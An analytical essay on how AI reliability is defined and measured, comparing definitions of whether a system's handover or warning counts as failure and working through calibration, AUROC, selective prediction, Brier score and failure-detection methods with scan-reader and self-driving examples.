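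Rabanser and colleagues also include warning in their definition of reliability. They derived four dimensions of reliability for AI agents from concerns that recur in the safety practices of aviation, nuclear power, rail, car-making and other industries. Consistency means behaving the same way when run again under the same conditions. Robustness means coping with changed conditions, and safety means keeping the harm from failures within bounds. Predictability covers whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail, so that it can pass the task on.

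They even prefer predictable failures to rarer ones that nobody can foresee. That preference holds where somebody can act on the warning in time, but it is too strong as a general rule. In the earlier comparison of two protective systems, when the plant kept running during repairs, the system that signalled nearly all its failures still did worse than the one that failed silently.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) keeps the classical form of the definition: an AI system is reliable if it performs its intended function over a stated period under stated conditions. Hong also led the 2023 paper on continuity. The new paper broadens the intended function to include sound reasoning for systems that write out their reasoning, such as chatbots and agents.

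Under Pan and colleagues' definition, a correct answer reached through an invalid argument is still a failure. They count it as "a successful and reliable behavior" when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and abstains or calls in a human reviewer instead of inventing a conclusion.

One example from Pan and colleagues shows why they count warning of failure as part of reliability. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, though no single component seems to have failed. If the assistant had detected that it couldn't confirm the procedure and referred the question, Pan and colleagues would count that as a success. A log of completed tasks would show only that the assistant didn't answer.

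### Is a handover a failure?

An AI that reads medical scans might give a wrong verdict but flag it, or it might give no verdict and refer the scan to a radiologist in time. The definitions treat these two events differently.

| Definition | Wrong verdict with a flag | No verdict, scan referred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC, 22989 | Counts against | Counts against, unless referral is intended behaviour |
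| TS 5723, as used by NIST | Counts against | Counts against, unless the requirement allows referral |
| Durán and Formanek | Counts against | Does not count, since there is no result to believe |
| Zhao and colleagues | Counts against | Not covered |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Better than an error without a flag | Counts in favour, if the system was likely to fail |
| Pan and colleagues | Counts against | Counts in favour, if justified |

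The conflict is sharpest over referral, when a system asks a person to take over. The ISO/IEC working group illustrates its method with a study of self-driving cars that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox tested on public roads in California. The failures in that study are disengagements, events in which the car leaves autonomous mode. A test driver records one when the car warns of a failure or when the driver has to take over to stay safe. A car that detects a problem and asks for help in time is therefore recorded as failing, just like a car whose driver has to take over without any warning.

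Pan and colleagues would count a comparable escalation by an AI agent as a success. But when they analyse the same California tests, they too define failure as a disengagement. They counted 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in the rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | No clear change |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 7% lower each month |
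| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 14% lower each month |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | No clear change |

Zoox's cars disengaged about seven times as often per mile as Waymo's, but the rate doesn't show how often a car warned its driver and how often the driver had to notice the problem unaided. The falling rates at Cruise and Pony AI could mean that the cars became better at driving or that they began to alert their drivers less readily. Pan and colleagues mention changes in the fleet and in the mix of routes as other influences. They also acknowledge that disengagements depend on human judgement and that disengagement counts leave out dangerous behaviour that nobody interrupts.

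Ranking cars by disengagements can make the more dangerous car look more reliable. Suppose two cars each drive 100,000 miles and meet 20 situations that they can't handle. The first car warns its driver in 18 of them, and the driver notices one of the other two, which makes 19 disengagements and one unnoticed danger. The second car never warns its driver, who notices 12 of the situations and misses eight. The second car ranks as more reliable, with 0.12 disengagements per 1,000 miles against 0.19, although it exposed people to eight times as many unnoticed dangers. A company could therefore improve its score by making its cars warn less.

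There are still good reasons to record a handover as a failure. The passenger wanted the car to drive, and a car that often needs help also needs a paid driver who stays awake. Disengagements are easy to count, while deciding whether each one was justified takes judgement. And if handovers didn't lower the score, a developer could get a perfect score with a car that hands over at every junction.

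The TS 5723 definition can accommodate both sides because it is based on performing "as required". If a car is required to drive the whole route, a handover is a failure. If it is required to drive the route or hand over with enough time for the driver to respond, such a handover meets the requirement. So the working group and Pan and colleagues can agree about what reliability is and still disagree about what the machine is supposed to do. What it is supposed to do depends on who is available to help. A test car has a trained driver, but an empty taxi has nobody to hand over to and needs another fallback, such as stopping at the roadside.

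Allowing for justified handovers raises the question of who decides whether a handover is justified, and by what standard. Suppose B refers its 100 flagged scans instead of giving verdicts on them. It decides the other 900 and gets 890 right. It would have got 40 of the referred scans wrong and 60 right.

| How to count B's referrals | B's successes in 1,000 scans | A's successes in 1,000 scans |
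| --- | --- | --- |
| Every referral is a failure | 890 | 950 |
| A referral is a success if B would have been wrong | 930 | 950 |
| A referral is a success if B had good grounds for doubt | Up to 990 | 950 |

B scores lower than A on the first two counts and can score higher only on the third. Pan and colleagues seem to favour the third, since they ask whether the system's reasoning was incomplete or unsupported, rather than whether its answer would have been wrong. That is fair, because the system can't identify in advance which of its doubtful verdicts are right. It also gives the developer the most latitude to count warnings as justified, because almost any difficult scan offers some grounds for doubt.

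They do set some limits. Their list of failures includes escalating too late, which fits the US road safety regulator's concern about alerts that come only just before a crash. They also want operators to track unnecessary interventions and the time people spend on reviews. Without these figures, a score that counted every referral as a success would have the same flaw as the safe failure fraction in functional safety, which rises when a component shuts the plant down needlessly.

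A handover should be recorded as a loss of service, because somebody else had to do the work. Silent failures and handovers that came too late to help should be counted separately. California already asked companies on its forms whether the car or the driver had initiated each disengagement, so part of this separation needed no new data.

### Do equal scores hide different failures?

The main argument for defining reliability as more than correctness is that two systems can be right equally often but fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues compare a system that fails on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks with one that fails on a different, unpredictable set each time it runs. They argue that developers can find the fault and put guardrails around it only in the first system.

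Two customer service agents might each handle ten types of request for an airline with a success rate of 60%. The steady agent always gets the same six types right and the same four wrong. The erratic agent has a 60% chance on every request, so it may approve a refund today and refuse an identical one tomorrow. After a trial period, the airline can send the steady agent's four bad types to its staff and let the agent handle the rest without error. Sorting requests by type wouldn't help with the erratic agent, because it is equally likely to fail on all of them.

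The example shows that a success rate leaves out something an operator needs, but not that a reliable system must give warnings. The steady agent never signalled anything. The airline found the pattern in the results and built the safeguard itself, and the safeguard will fail if the agent gets a new type of request it can't handle.

It may even be easier to get a warning from the erratic agent. If the airline submits each refund request twice, the erratic agent's two decisions will differ about 48% of the time, and each difference is a sign that something is wrong. The steady agent makes the same mistake both times, so comparing its decisions doesn't reveal the mistake. Consistency helps people who can study a system's failures in advance, while a warning helps people who must decide whether to trust a particular output. Rabanser and colleagues are right to measure the two separately, because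 a system that does well on one may do badly on the other.

In one example of harm from Rabanser and colleagues, an Air Canada customer asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for a family funeral. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy ruled this out, and the airline refused the refund. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues count the wrong answer as one reliability failure, and also object that the chatbot gave no sign of uncertainty and had no means of deferring to an authoritative source. A definition of reliability based only on correctness would count only the wrong answer as a failure. The missing warning matters because the customer relied on the chatbot's reply when buying a full-fare ticket.

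### Would a good enough system need no warnings?

A sceptic can reply that the distinction between being right and warning of failure is temporary. A system that is always right is also consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence every time. If AI keeps improving, measuring warnings separately distracts from making systems more accurate.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument only for perfect accuracy. Current agents still fail on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder tests as the agents improve. As long as some errors remain, it matters whether anyone can tell which outputs are wrong.

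An AI system that gets every test case right may still need to warn of failure. A scan reader could be right about every image in its test set and still lose its connection to the scanner or receive images from a damaged detector. Perfect accuracy would remove the need to flag doubtful results on ordinary scans, but the system would still need to report when it isn't working and detect when a case lies outside the range where its accuracy has been measured.

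A practical version of the objection applies to systems well short of perfect. B flags 80% of its errors and about 6% of its correct verdicts, so 40 of its 100 flags point to real errors. Suppose a better version makes only five errors in 1,000 scans but flags errors and correct verdicts at the same rates. It would catch four errors and raise about 63 false alarms, so only one flag in 17 would point to a real error. Radiologists would still do about two thirds as much rereading as before, but catch only a tenth as many errors by doing it. As accuracy rises, warnings have to become more selective to stay useful, and at some point a hospital might reasonably decide that they no longer justify the work.

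That decision depends on how much harm an error can do as well as how rare it is. Aircraft navigation systems may give many cautious alerts for each real danger because a single failure without warning near the ground can be fatal. A program that suggests document titles could do without warnings even if it were far less accurate.

### Should the wider idea have another name?

Engineers can object that the wider idea is already called dependability. In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, reliability is only one part of dependability. Using "reliability" for the whole could confuse it with a quantity that engineers have calculated for decades.

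Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the overlap but call their approach a "working operationalization, not a redefinition", meaning a set of things researchers can measure today while the field works out a formal theory. They considered retitling their paper after reviewers commented on the point, but kept the title because other researchers were already citing it. They chose "reliability" over "dependability" because they leave out availability and ease of repair, which depend more on the computers that run an agent than on its behaviour. They avoided "trustworthiness" because in AI it also covers fairness, privacy and other matters outside their scope.

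Rabanser and colleagues also doubt that the classical definition can yet apply to AI agents. It assumes that failure is clearly defined, the mix of tasks is known and operating conditions are fixed. But an agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, encounter web pages and instructions that its designers didn't foresee, and behave differently as the software around it changes. Pan and colleagues face the same difficulties but conclude that engineers should specify what counts as failure, the mix of tasks and the operating conditions for each system before calling it reliable, and should retest it after any significant change. The two groups disagree mostly about timing, since Rabanser and colleagues also want such formal statements eventually.

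Their case for the word "reliability" is weaker than their case for the measurements. They write that safety-critical standards use the word for the behaviour they study, but this is often untrue for warnings. Functional safety has a separate measure, diagnostic coverage, and the aviation rules for GPS put reliability and alerts in separate clauses.

Switching to "dependability" would not solve the problem either, because the older taxonomy of dependability has no attribute that corresponds to predictability. Rabanser and colleagues match consistency and robustness to what that taxonomy calls reliability, the continuity of correct service, and they match safety to its attribute of the same name. They name no counterpart for predictability.

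The established term that includes warning of failure is "integrity", which comes from aircraft navigation. But ISO/IEC already give the word two other meanings in their trustworthiness vocabulary: that nobody has altered data without permission, and that information is accurate and complete.

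## How is the ability to warn of failure measured apart from accuracy?

People need to measure the ability to warn of failure separately from accuracy, whatever they call it. Otherwise a very accurate system that never warns can outscore a less accurate one that catches most of its own mistakes. This can happen with the Brier score, a common measure of confidence estimates, and the same problem affects the predictability score that Rabanser and colleagues give to AI agents.

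A third scan reader, C, is 98% accurate and never flags anything, so it gets 20 of the 1,000 scans wrong, all without warning. B gets 50 wrong, but only 10 without warning. Which one a hospital should buy depends on the consequences of errors and the expense of second readings. But only B indicates which verdicts to doubt, so a measure of warning ability should rank it first.

### Counting the flags

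| Reader B | Verdict wrong | Verdict right | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 890 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

B's diagnostic coverage is therefore 80%, and 40% of the verdicts it flags are wrong. It flags 6.3% of its correct verdicts, and 1.1% of the verdicts it doesn't flag are wrong.

Weather forecasters use the same kind of table, and two of their measures of false alarms have confusingly similar names. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines the false alarm ratio as the share of warnings that turn out wrong, and the false alarm rate as the share of uneventful cases that drew a warning. B's false alarm ratio is 60% and its false alarm rate is 6.3%. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 6.3% figure to radiologists even though most of the flags they check would be mistaken.

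All these figures depend on how readily the system flags possible errors, so a detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. The overall accuracy of the flags is also a poor measure, because it can favor a system that never warns of failure. If a flag counts as predicting an error and no flag as predicting a correct verdict, B's predictions are right on 930 scans out of 1,000, while A's are right on 950 even though it never flags anything.

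B's 80% also rests on only 50 errors, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. A more accurate system would make fewer errors on a test of the same size, so we would learn less about its warnings. A reader that erred once in 1,000 scans would have to read about 50,000 to produce 50 errors.

### Why calibration is not enough

Many AI systems state a confidence, such as 90%, instead of raising a flag. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success, and the usual measure of it is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the outputs into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that were correct:

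ECE = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of outputs in bin k, N is the total number of outputs, aₖ is the share correct in that bin, and cₖ is the average confidence there. An ECE of zero means perfect calibration. Because A is right 95% of the time, its ECE is 0.04 if it states 99% confidence in every verdict and zero if it states 95%.

System A's developers can make it perfectly calibrated without changing how it examines scans, by printing its overall accuracy beside every verdict. If that accuracy is 95%, a radiologist can expect about 50 errors in 1,000 scans but can't tell from the number which scans to reread.

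*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) states that a good match between forecast and observed probabilities does not by itself show how useful the forecasts are. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) likewise notes that calibrated forecasts are not hard to produce if they don't have to be informative.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a reader states 91% confidence on half its scans and 99% on the other half, and is right on 95% of each half. Princeton University's *Methodology*, a web page on how Rabanser and colleagues score agents, uses ten bins of equal width. Both confidence levels fall in the top bin, where they average 95%, so the ECE is zero. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses 15 bins, which would separate the two levels and give the same reader an ECE of 0.04.

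### Measuring discrimination

Discrimination is the ability of a confidence score to rank correct outputs above wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

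A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Pairing each of B's 950 correct verdicts with each of its 50 wrong ones makes 47,500 pairs. B flagged only the wrong verdict in 35,600 pairs (890 × 40), only the correct verdict in 600, and both or neither in 11,300, which are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (35,600 + 5,650) ÷ 47,500, or 0.87. A and C each score 0.5 because all their pairs are tied.

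The score can depend heavily on how ties are treated. The formula in the paper by Rabanser and colleagues counts only pairs in which the success has strictly higher confidence than the failure. Taken literally, it would give B 0.75 and A and C zero, as if their confidence were exactly backwards. Princeton University's page counts ties as half, which is sensible for agents that state round percentages and so produce many ties.

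AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Suppose B stated 99% confidence on its unflagged scans and 90% on its flagged ones. It would be badly overconfident about the flagged scans, of which it gets only 60% right, but its AUROC would still be 0.87. The hospital could use past records to correct this, reading "90%" as "60%". Zhu and Ebert, specialists in weather forecasting, write that statistical correction can in principle always repair calibration but cannot improve a forecast's power to separate one kind of case from another. A states 95% confidence on every scan, so relabelling that figure would not help anyone find an error.

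AUROC also doesn't depend on how many errors there are, so a reader that got half its scans wrong could still score 0.87. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) uses AUROC for this reason, to compare methods of detecting failure without favouring those used with more accurate models.

Accuracy still has some effect on AUROC. A more accurate model may make only subtle mistakes, which are harder to flag. The fairest comparison is between two confidence scores for the same set of verdicts.

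### Error rate against answered share

A system with a confidence score can refer its least confident cases and decide the rest. Machine-learning researchers call this selective prediction. They measure it with a curve that plots the error rate on the cases the system decides against the share of all cases that it decides.

| Answered share | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Error rate, C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
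| 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 5.0% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

A and C have flat curves because they can only pick scans to refer at random. B's curve falls as B refers its flagged scans, and drops below C's once B answers less than about 92% of scans. It stops falling at 90%, when B has no flagged scans left to refer. A finer confidence score might keep lowering the error rate beyond that point.

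Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish two ways to calculate an error rate from the errors that remain. Selective risk divides them by the cases answered, which for B gives 10 in 900, or 1.1%. This is the error rate for patients whose scans B has decided. Generalized risk divides them by all cases, which gives 10 in 1,000, or 1.0%, the share of all patients who suffer a silent failure.

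Researchers often summarize the curve by its average height, called the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). A scores 0.050, B 0.013 and C 0.020, where lower is better. Traub and colleagues object that the AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If the evaluator ranks 1,000 scans by confidence, an error on the top-ranked scan counts at every point of the curve, including the points where only a few scans are in the average, so it adds nearly eleven times as much to the AURC as an error at rank 500.

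Their alternative averages the generalized risk instead, and under this measure the top-ranked error adds only about twice as much. A scores 0.025, B 0.0075 and C 0.010. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six data sets, changing the measure substantially altered the rankings on five of them. Someone worried about safety might still want the heavier weighting, since referral is least likely to catch the most confident errors.

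Both areas are designed to reward accuracy as well as warning. Traub and colleagues want this because a system can prevent silent failures either by making fewer errors or by detecting more of them. Such a measure is therefore suitable for comparing complete systems, but it cannot show how much of a good result came from the warnings.

### When should a system refer a case?

The curve shows the available trade-offs but not which one to choose. To choose, evaluators need to know how bad an error is compared with a referral. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits this approach to Chow, who published it in 1970.

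Suppose a silent error costs E, a referral costs R, and the person who receives the case always resolves it correctly. If the chance that the system's verdict is wrong is p, letting it decide costs pE on average, and referring the case costs R. Referral is therefore cheaper when

p > R ÷ E

For example, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) considers a referral that costs 0.2 times as much as an error. The system should then decide the case itself whenever its confidence is above 80%. Confidences of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so the figure only has to fall on the correct side of 80%. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a referral cost that can vary from case to case, as it would if a second opinion cost more at night.

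Suppose a referral costs 1 and a silent error costs E. B's flagged verdicts are wrong 40% of the time, so they are worth referring if E is more than 2.5. Its unflagged verdicts are wrong 1.1% of the time, so they are worth referring only if E is more than 90. Between those values, B should refer the 100 flagged scans and decide the rest, at a total cost of 100 + 10E. C's total cost is 20E, so B is cheaper than C only when E is more than 10.

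| Cost of one silent error | A | B | C | Radiologists read every scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 250 | 150 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 500 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

B is the best choice when a silent error is between 10 and 90 times as bad as a referral. If an error is less than 10 times as bad, C's extra accuracy is worth more than B's warnings. If it is more than 90 times as bad, a radiologist should read everything.

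The comparison between B and C depends heavily on the assumption that referral always resolves the case. If the radiologist gets a share q of the referred scans wrong, the threshold rises to R ÷ E + q. Suppose q is 10%, which is plausible for scans that are hard enough to flag. B's 100 referrals then produce 10 errors, in addition to its 10 silent ones. This total of 20 errors is the same as C's, but B also has the cost of the referrals, so it is never cheaper than C, however costly errors are.

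The rule also needs calibrated probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong. For example, the overconfident version of B assigns 90% confidence to scans it gets right only 60% of the time. If a silent error carries a penalty of 5, the system should refer any verdict with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. This version estimates the chance at 10%, so it refers nothing and its total penalty is 250 instead of 150, although its ranking is as good as before.

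A hospital that knows only the ranking can still choose a threshold by testing different ones on past cases. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues point out that if an agent has good discrimination but poor calibration, its operators can let it handle the half of its tasks it is most confident about and send the rest to people.

### The Brier score

Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by stating something other than what they believed. The modern version takes the confidence c for each output and the outcome y, which is 1 if the output was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and averages the squared difference:

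Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Brier's original version added up the squared differences for every possible outcome, so for two outcomes its values are twice as large.

A little algebra shows why the score rewards honesty. If an output has a chance p of being correct and the system states confidence c, the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

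Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero when c equals p, so the system does best by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. But the second term remains even when the confidence is exactly right, and its size depends on how likely the system is to be correct.

Now give all three readers calibrated confidences. A always states 95% and C always states 98%. B states 60% for flagged scans and 98.9% for the others. The scores are:

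- A: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475
- B: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.989 × 0.011 = 0.034
- C: 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196

C wins easily, with an AUROC of 0.5 and a confidence figure that never varies.

Allan Murphy, another pioneer of forecast verification, split the Brier score in 1973 into parts that explain this result. The formulas, as given by Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, are:

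Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

miscalibration = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × (cₖ − aₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × (aₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

Here nₖ is the number of outputs with confidence cₖ, aₖ is the share of those outputs that were correct, and a is the system's overall accuracy. Resolution is high when outputs with different stated confidences are correct at different rates.

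| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |
| B | 0 | 0.0136 | 0.0475 | 0.0339 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |

B's flags lower its score by 0.0136. Raising accuracy from 95% to 98% without any warnings lowers the score by 0.0279, about twice as much.

Forecasters call the miscalibration term "reliability", which gives the word another meaning. In their sense, A is perfectly reliable as long as it prints 95% beside every verdict. This doesn't measure how often A is right or whether it keeps running, and it doesn't require A to single out any of its errors.

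Zhu and Ebert remark that the uncertainty term has nothing to do with the quality of a forecast. This is true of weather, where two forecasters in the same city face the same rain, so the term is equal for both and doesn't affect which ranks higher. But an AI system's confidence is a forecast of its own success, so its accuracy determines the uncertainty term. Comparing B with C by Brier score is therefore like comparing a forecaster in a changeable climate with one in a desert. In a similar example from the meteorologists' working group, a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but little value.

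As one remedy, *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) suggests measuring how much better the stated confidences score than a constant one. A and C then show no improvement. B improves by 0.0136, which is 29% of the 0.0475 it would have scored with a constant 95%. Siegert cautions that a constant average is often too easy to beat. If a hospital already knows that images from one old scanner cause more errors, it could use each scanner's error rate as the benchmark and credit the reader only for what its confidence adds.

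Resolution alone is inadequate because it ignores the direction of predictions. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a classifier whose predictions are exactly backwards has the highest possible resolution. The fault shows up in the miscalibration term and in the AUROC, which would be zero.

### The predictability score for AI agents

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as "independent of raw accuracy". They calculate three measures from an agent's stated confidence: one minus the expected calibration error (ECE), the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), and one minus the Brier score. Only the Brier measure counts towards the predictability score, which makes up a third of an agent's overall reliability score. Princeton University's page adds a fourth measure, based on the area under the error curve, which also doesn't count towards predictability. This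 measure is 0 if the confidence ranks outputs no better than chance and 1 if it ranks them as well as possible.

The three readers would score as follows, with higher being better in every column:

| | Accuracy | 1 − ECE | AUROC | Error-curve measure | Predictability (1 − Brier score) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.953 |
| B | 95% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.966 |
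| C | 98% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.980 |

C gets the highest score for predictability, although it can never recognise when it is likely to fail.

Princeton University's page justifies the choice on the grounds that the Brier score already contains calibration and "refinement". But refinement usually means uncertainty minus resolution, so the score still depends on accuracy. The paper's own example, which compares two code-review agents, has the same weakness. One agent states 70% confidence on everything, and the other states 95% on correct submissions and 30% on incorrect ones. If both are right 70% of the time, their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.029, and the score rightly favours the second agent, which separates its successes from its failures perfectly. Yet reader C, with a constant 98%, would get a better Brier score than that agent too.

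The effect is large enough to matter in real comparisons. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an agent with 80.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.54 scores 0.81 for predictability, while one with 62.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.71 scores 0.74. If each agent had stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every task, they would have scored 0.84 and 0.76.

One argument for counting accuracy is that someone who trusts every verdict from C will be wrong only 2% of the time, and in that sense C is the most predictable of the three. The Brier score also works well for choosing between confidence estimates for the same outputs, where the uncertainty term is equal. But *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) had already warned that scores of this kind can blur the result when a use depends specifically on ranking or calibration. Deciding which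 of an agent's outputs to check depends on ranking.

Rabanser and colleagues adjust some of their other measures for accuracy. They express robustness as accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones. They could similarly divide the Brier score by the score that a constant, calibrated confidence would get. They also publish AUROC separately and stress that progress in calibration does not imply progress in discrimination, so readers need not rely on the combined figure. *ShiftGuard* avoids the problem by reporting AUROC for detecting errors, calibration error and Brier score separately, along with the error rates when the system answers 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% of questions.

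## How can an AI system detect that it is likely to fail?

An AI system can detect many of its likely failures, but only indirectly, because it has no correct answer to compare with its own. Some methods check that the sensors work, some compare the input with the training data, and others check whether several attempts at the same task disagree. Nearly all of them miss a mistake that the system makes confidently and repeatedly on ordinary-looking input. Detecting such a mistake usually requires a monitor with a different source of information.

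In 2019 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a four-year programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning. According to Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI to Tell You When It's Dumb*, the agency wanted AI tools that could draw on experience, analyse their own decisions and alert people when a task was beyond them. Nextgov gives the example of a program that classifies dogs perfectly in sunshine but mistakes a golden retriever for a black Labrador when it is cloudy.

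### Checks for inoperability

The simplest checks involve no AI. A watchdog timer is a counter, often in separate hardware, that the main program has to reset at short intervals. If the program freezes, the counter runs out and the watchdog restarts the computer or switches to the fallback. Like a timeout, it can't catch a wrong verdict that arrives on time.

Other checks test the input. Software can reject an image that is black, blurred or the wrong size, or compare the readings of two sensors that should agree. Partial loss of vision is harder to catch, as in the Tesla crashes.

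Watching a system's behaviour over many trips can reveal a degraded sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe "safety performance indicators", which track minor lapses that may precede serious ones. For example, a self-driving car may have to stay at least a metre from pedestrians. If one car breaks that rule unusually often, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does, the design or its safety argument is probably deficient. However, the indicator can miss a fault if the car measures the distance with the same sensors, because a camera too dirty to show a pedestrian would record no violation.

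A system can also check whether it is inside its operational design domain, the conditions its designers intended it for. A satellite receiver and a clock can confirm that a car is on a permitted road at a permitted hour. Heavy rain and roadworks are harder to check for, because the car has to recognise them with its own perception software. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want evidence that this recognition is accurate enough. Otherwise, fog could stop the car from both seeing the road and detecting the fog.

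### Unfamiliar inputs

A system may be working normally, within its permitted conditions, and still receive something unlike its training data. A common way to detect this is to compare the network's internal summaries of its inputs, each a long list of numbers. Developers record the summaries of the training images and flag any new image whose summary is far from all of them. *New Framework Empowers AI to Recognize Its Own Limitations in Cancer Diagnosis* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports on a recent system intended to signal uncertainty about unfamiliar cancer cases.

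The developers have to choose the distance at which the detector flags a scan. Suppose they set it so that the detector flags 1% of familiar scans, and one scan in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Even if the detector catches every unfamiliar scan, it also raises about ten false alarms for every 1,000 scans, so only about one flag in 11 is correct.

Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of error. A scan reader may read images from a new scanner well but misread an ordinary one, in which case the detector would flag the wrong scan. The distance also depends on what the network has learned to represent. If the network ignores the detail that marks a rare tumour, it will represent the image as similar to healthy ones, so the reader will miss the tumour and the detector will miss that the image is unfamiliar. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a related weakness, which is that people can drastically change a classifier's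 output by altering an image too slightly for anyone to notice.

Such a detector is also hard to test, because developers can only test it on unusual cases they have thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an accident involving a Cruise robotaxi and ask whether any test set would have included pedestrians being thrown under the wheels.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour another approach for vehicles, in which the software continually predicts what its sensors should show next. A large gap between prediction and reading counts as a surprise and triggers slower, more thorough analysis. For example, if a vehicle ahead suddenly vanishes from view, the software might infer that something undetected is hiding it, such as a white truck against clouds, and change lanes as a precaution. They expect this design to justify only modest confidence, so they would still back it up with a conventional emergency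 system.

### Doubt about a single output

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task. For example, developers might train five models to read scans, using the same images but different random starting points. On one scan, all five estimate a 50% chance of cancer. On another, the estimates are 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 95%. The average is 50% both times, but the agreement on the first scan suggests that the image is ambiguous, while the spread on the second suggests that the training data was not enough to determine how to read such images. Both scans need a radiologist, and the second may also be a reason to collect more data. However, if the training labels contain a consistent mistake, all five models can learn it and agree on the wrong answer.

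A single system's outputs can also conflict from one moment to the next. Bloomfield and Rushby recount how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the collision, the car's software classified the victim at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and never established the victim's path. If the software had treated the changing labels as a warning, the car might have slowed down seconds before impact.

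Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the right one. The developers choose a miss rate they can accept, α, and set aside n labelled cases that the model did not train on. They give each case an error score, which is one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. They then rank the scores from lowest to highest and take as the threshold the score at position

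k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

For a new case, the system returns every label whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

Suppose a hospital sets aside 19 scans and accepts a miss rate of 10%. Then k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th lowest score is 0.70, the system returns every label with a probability of at least 30%. If it gives a scan an 85% probability of being healthy, it returns only the label "healthy". If it gives 55% to healthy and 45% to cancer, it returns both labels and refers the scan.

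The set will include the correct label at least 90% of the time, because the new scan's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the other 19, and 18 of those places are within the threshold. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that the 20 scans were equally likely to arrive in any order. The model doesn't have to be good, since a poor one returns both labels more often. But if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts seeing different patients, the assumption may fail, and the method doesn't detect when its guarantee no longer holds.

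The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose that out of 1,000 scans, 800 get one label and 200 get both. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so all 100 permitted misses could fall among the 800 scans the system decides itself, giving those scans an error rate of 12.5%. The 90% is also an average over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. With only 19 calibration scans, there is about a one in 12 chance that the long-run figure is below 80%, so a hospital would want hundreds.

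### Signals from language models

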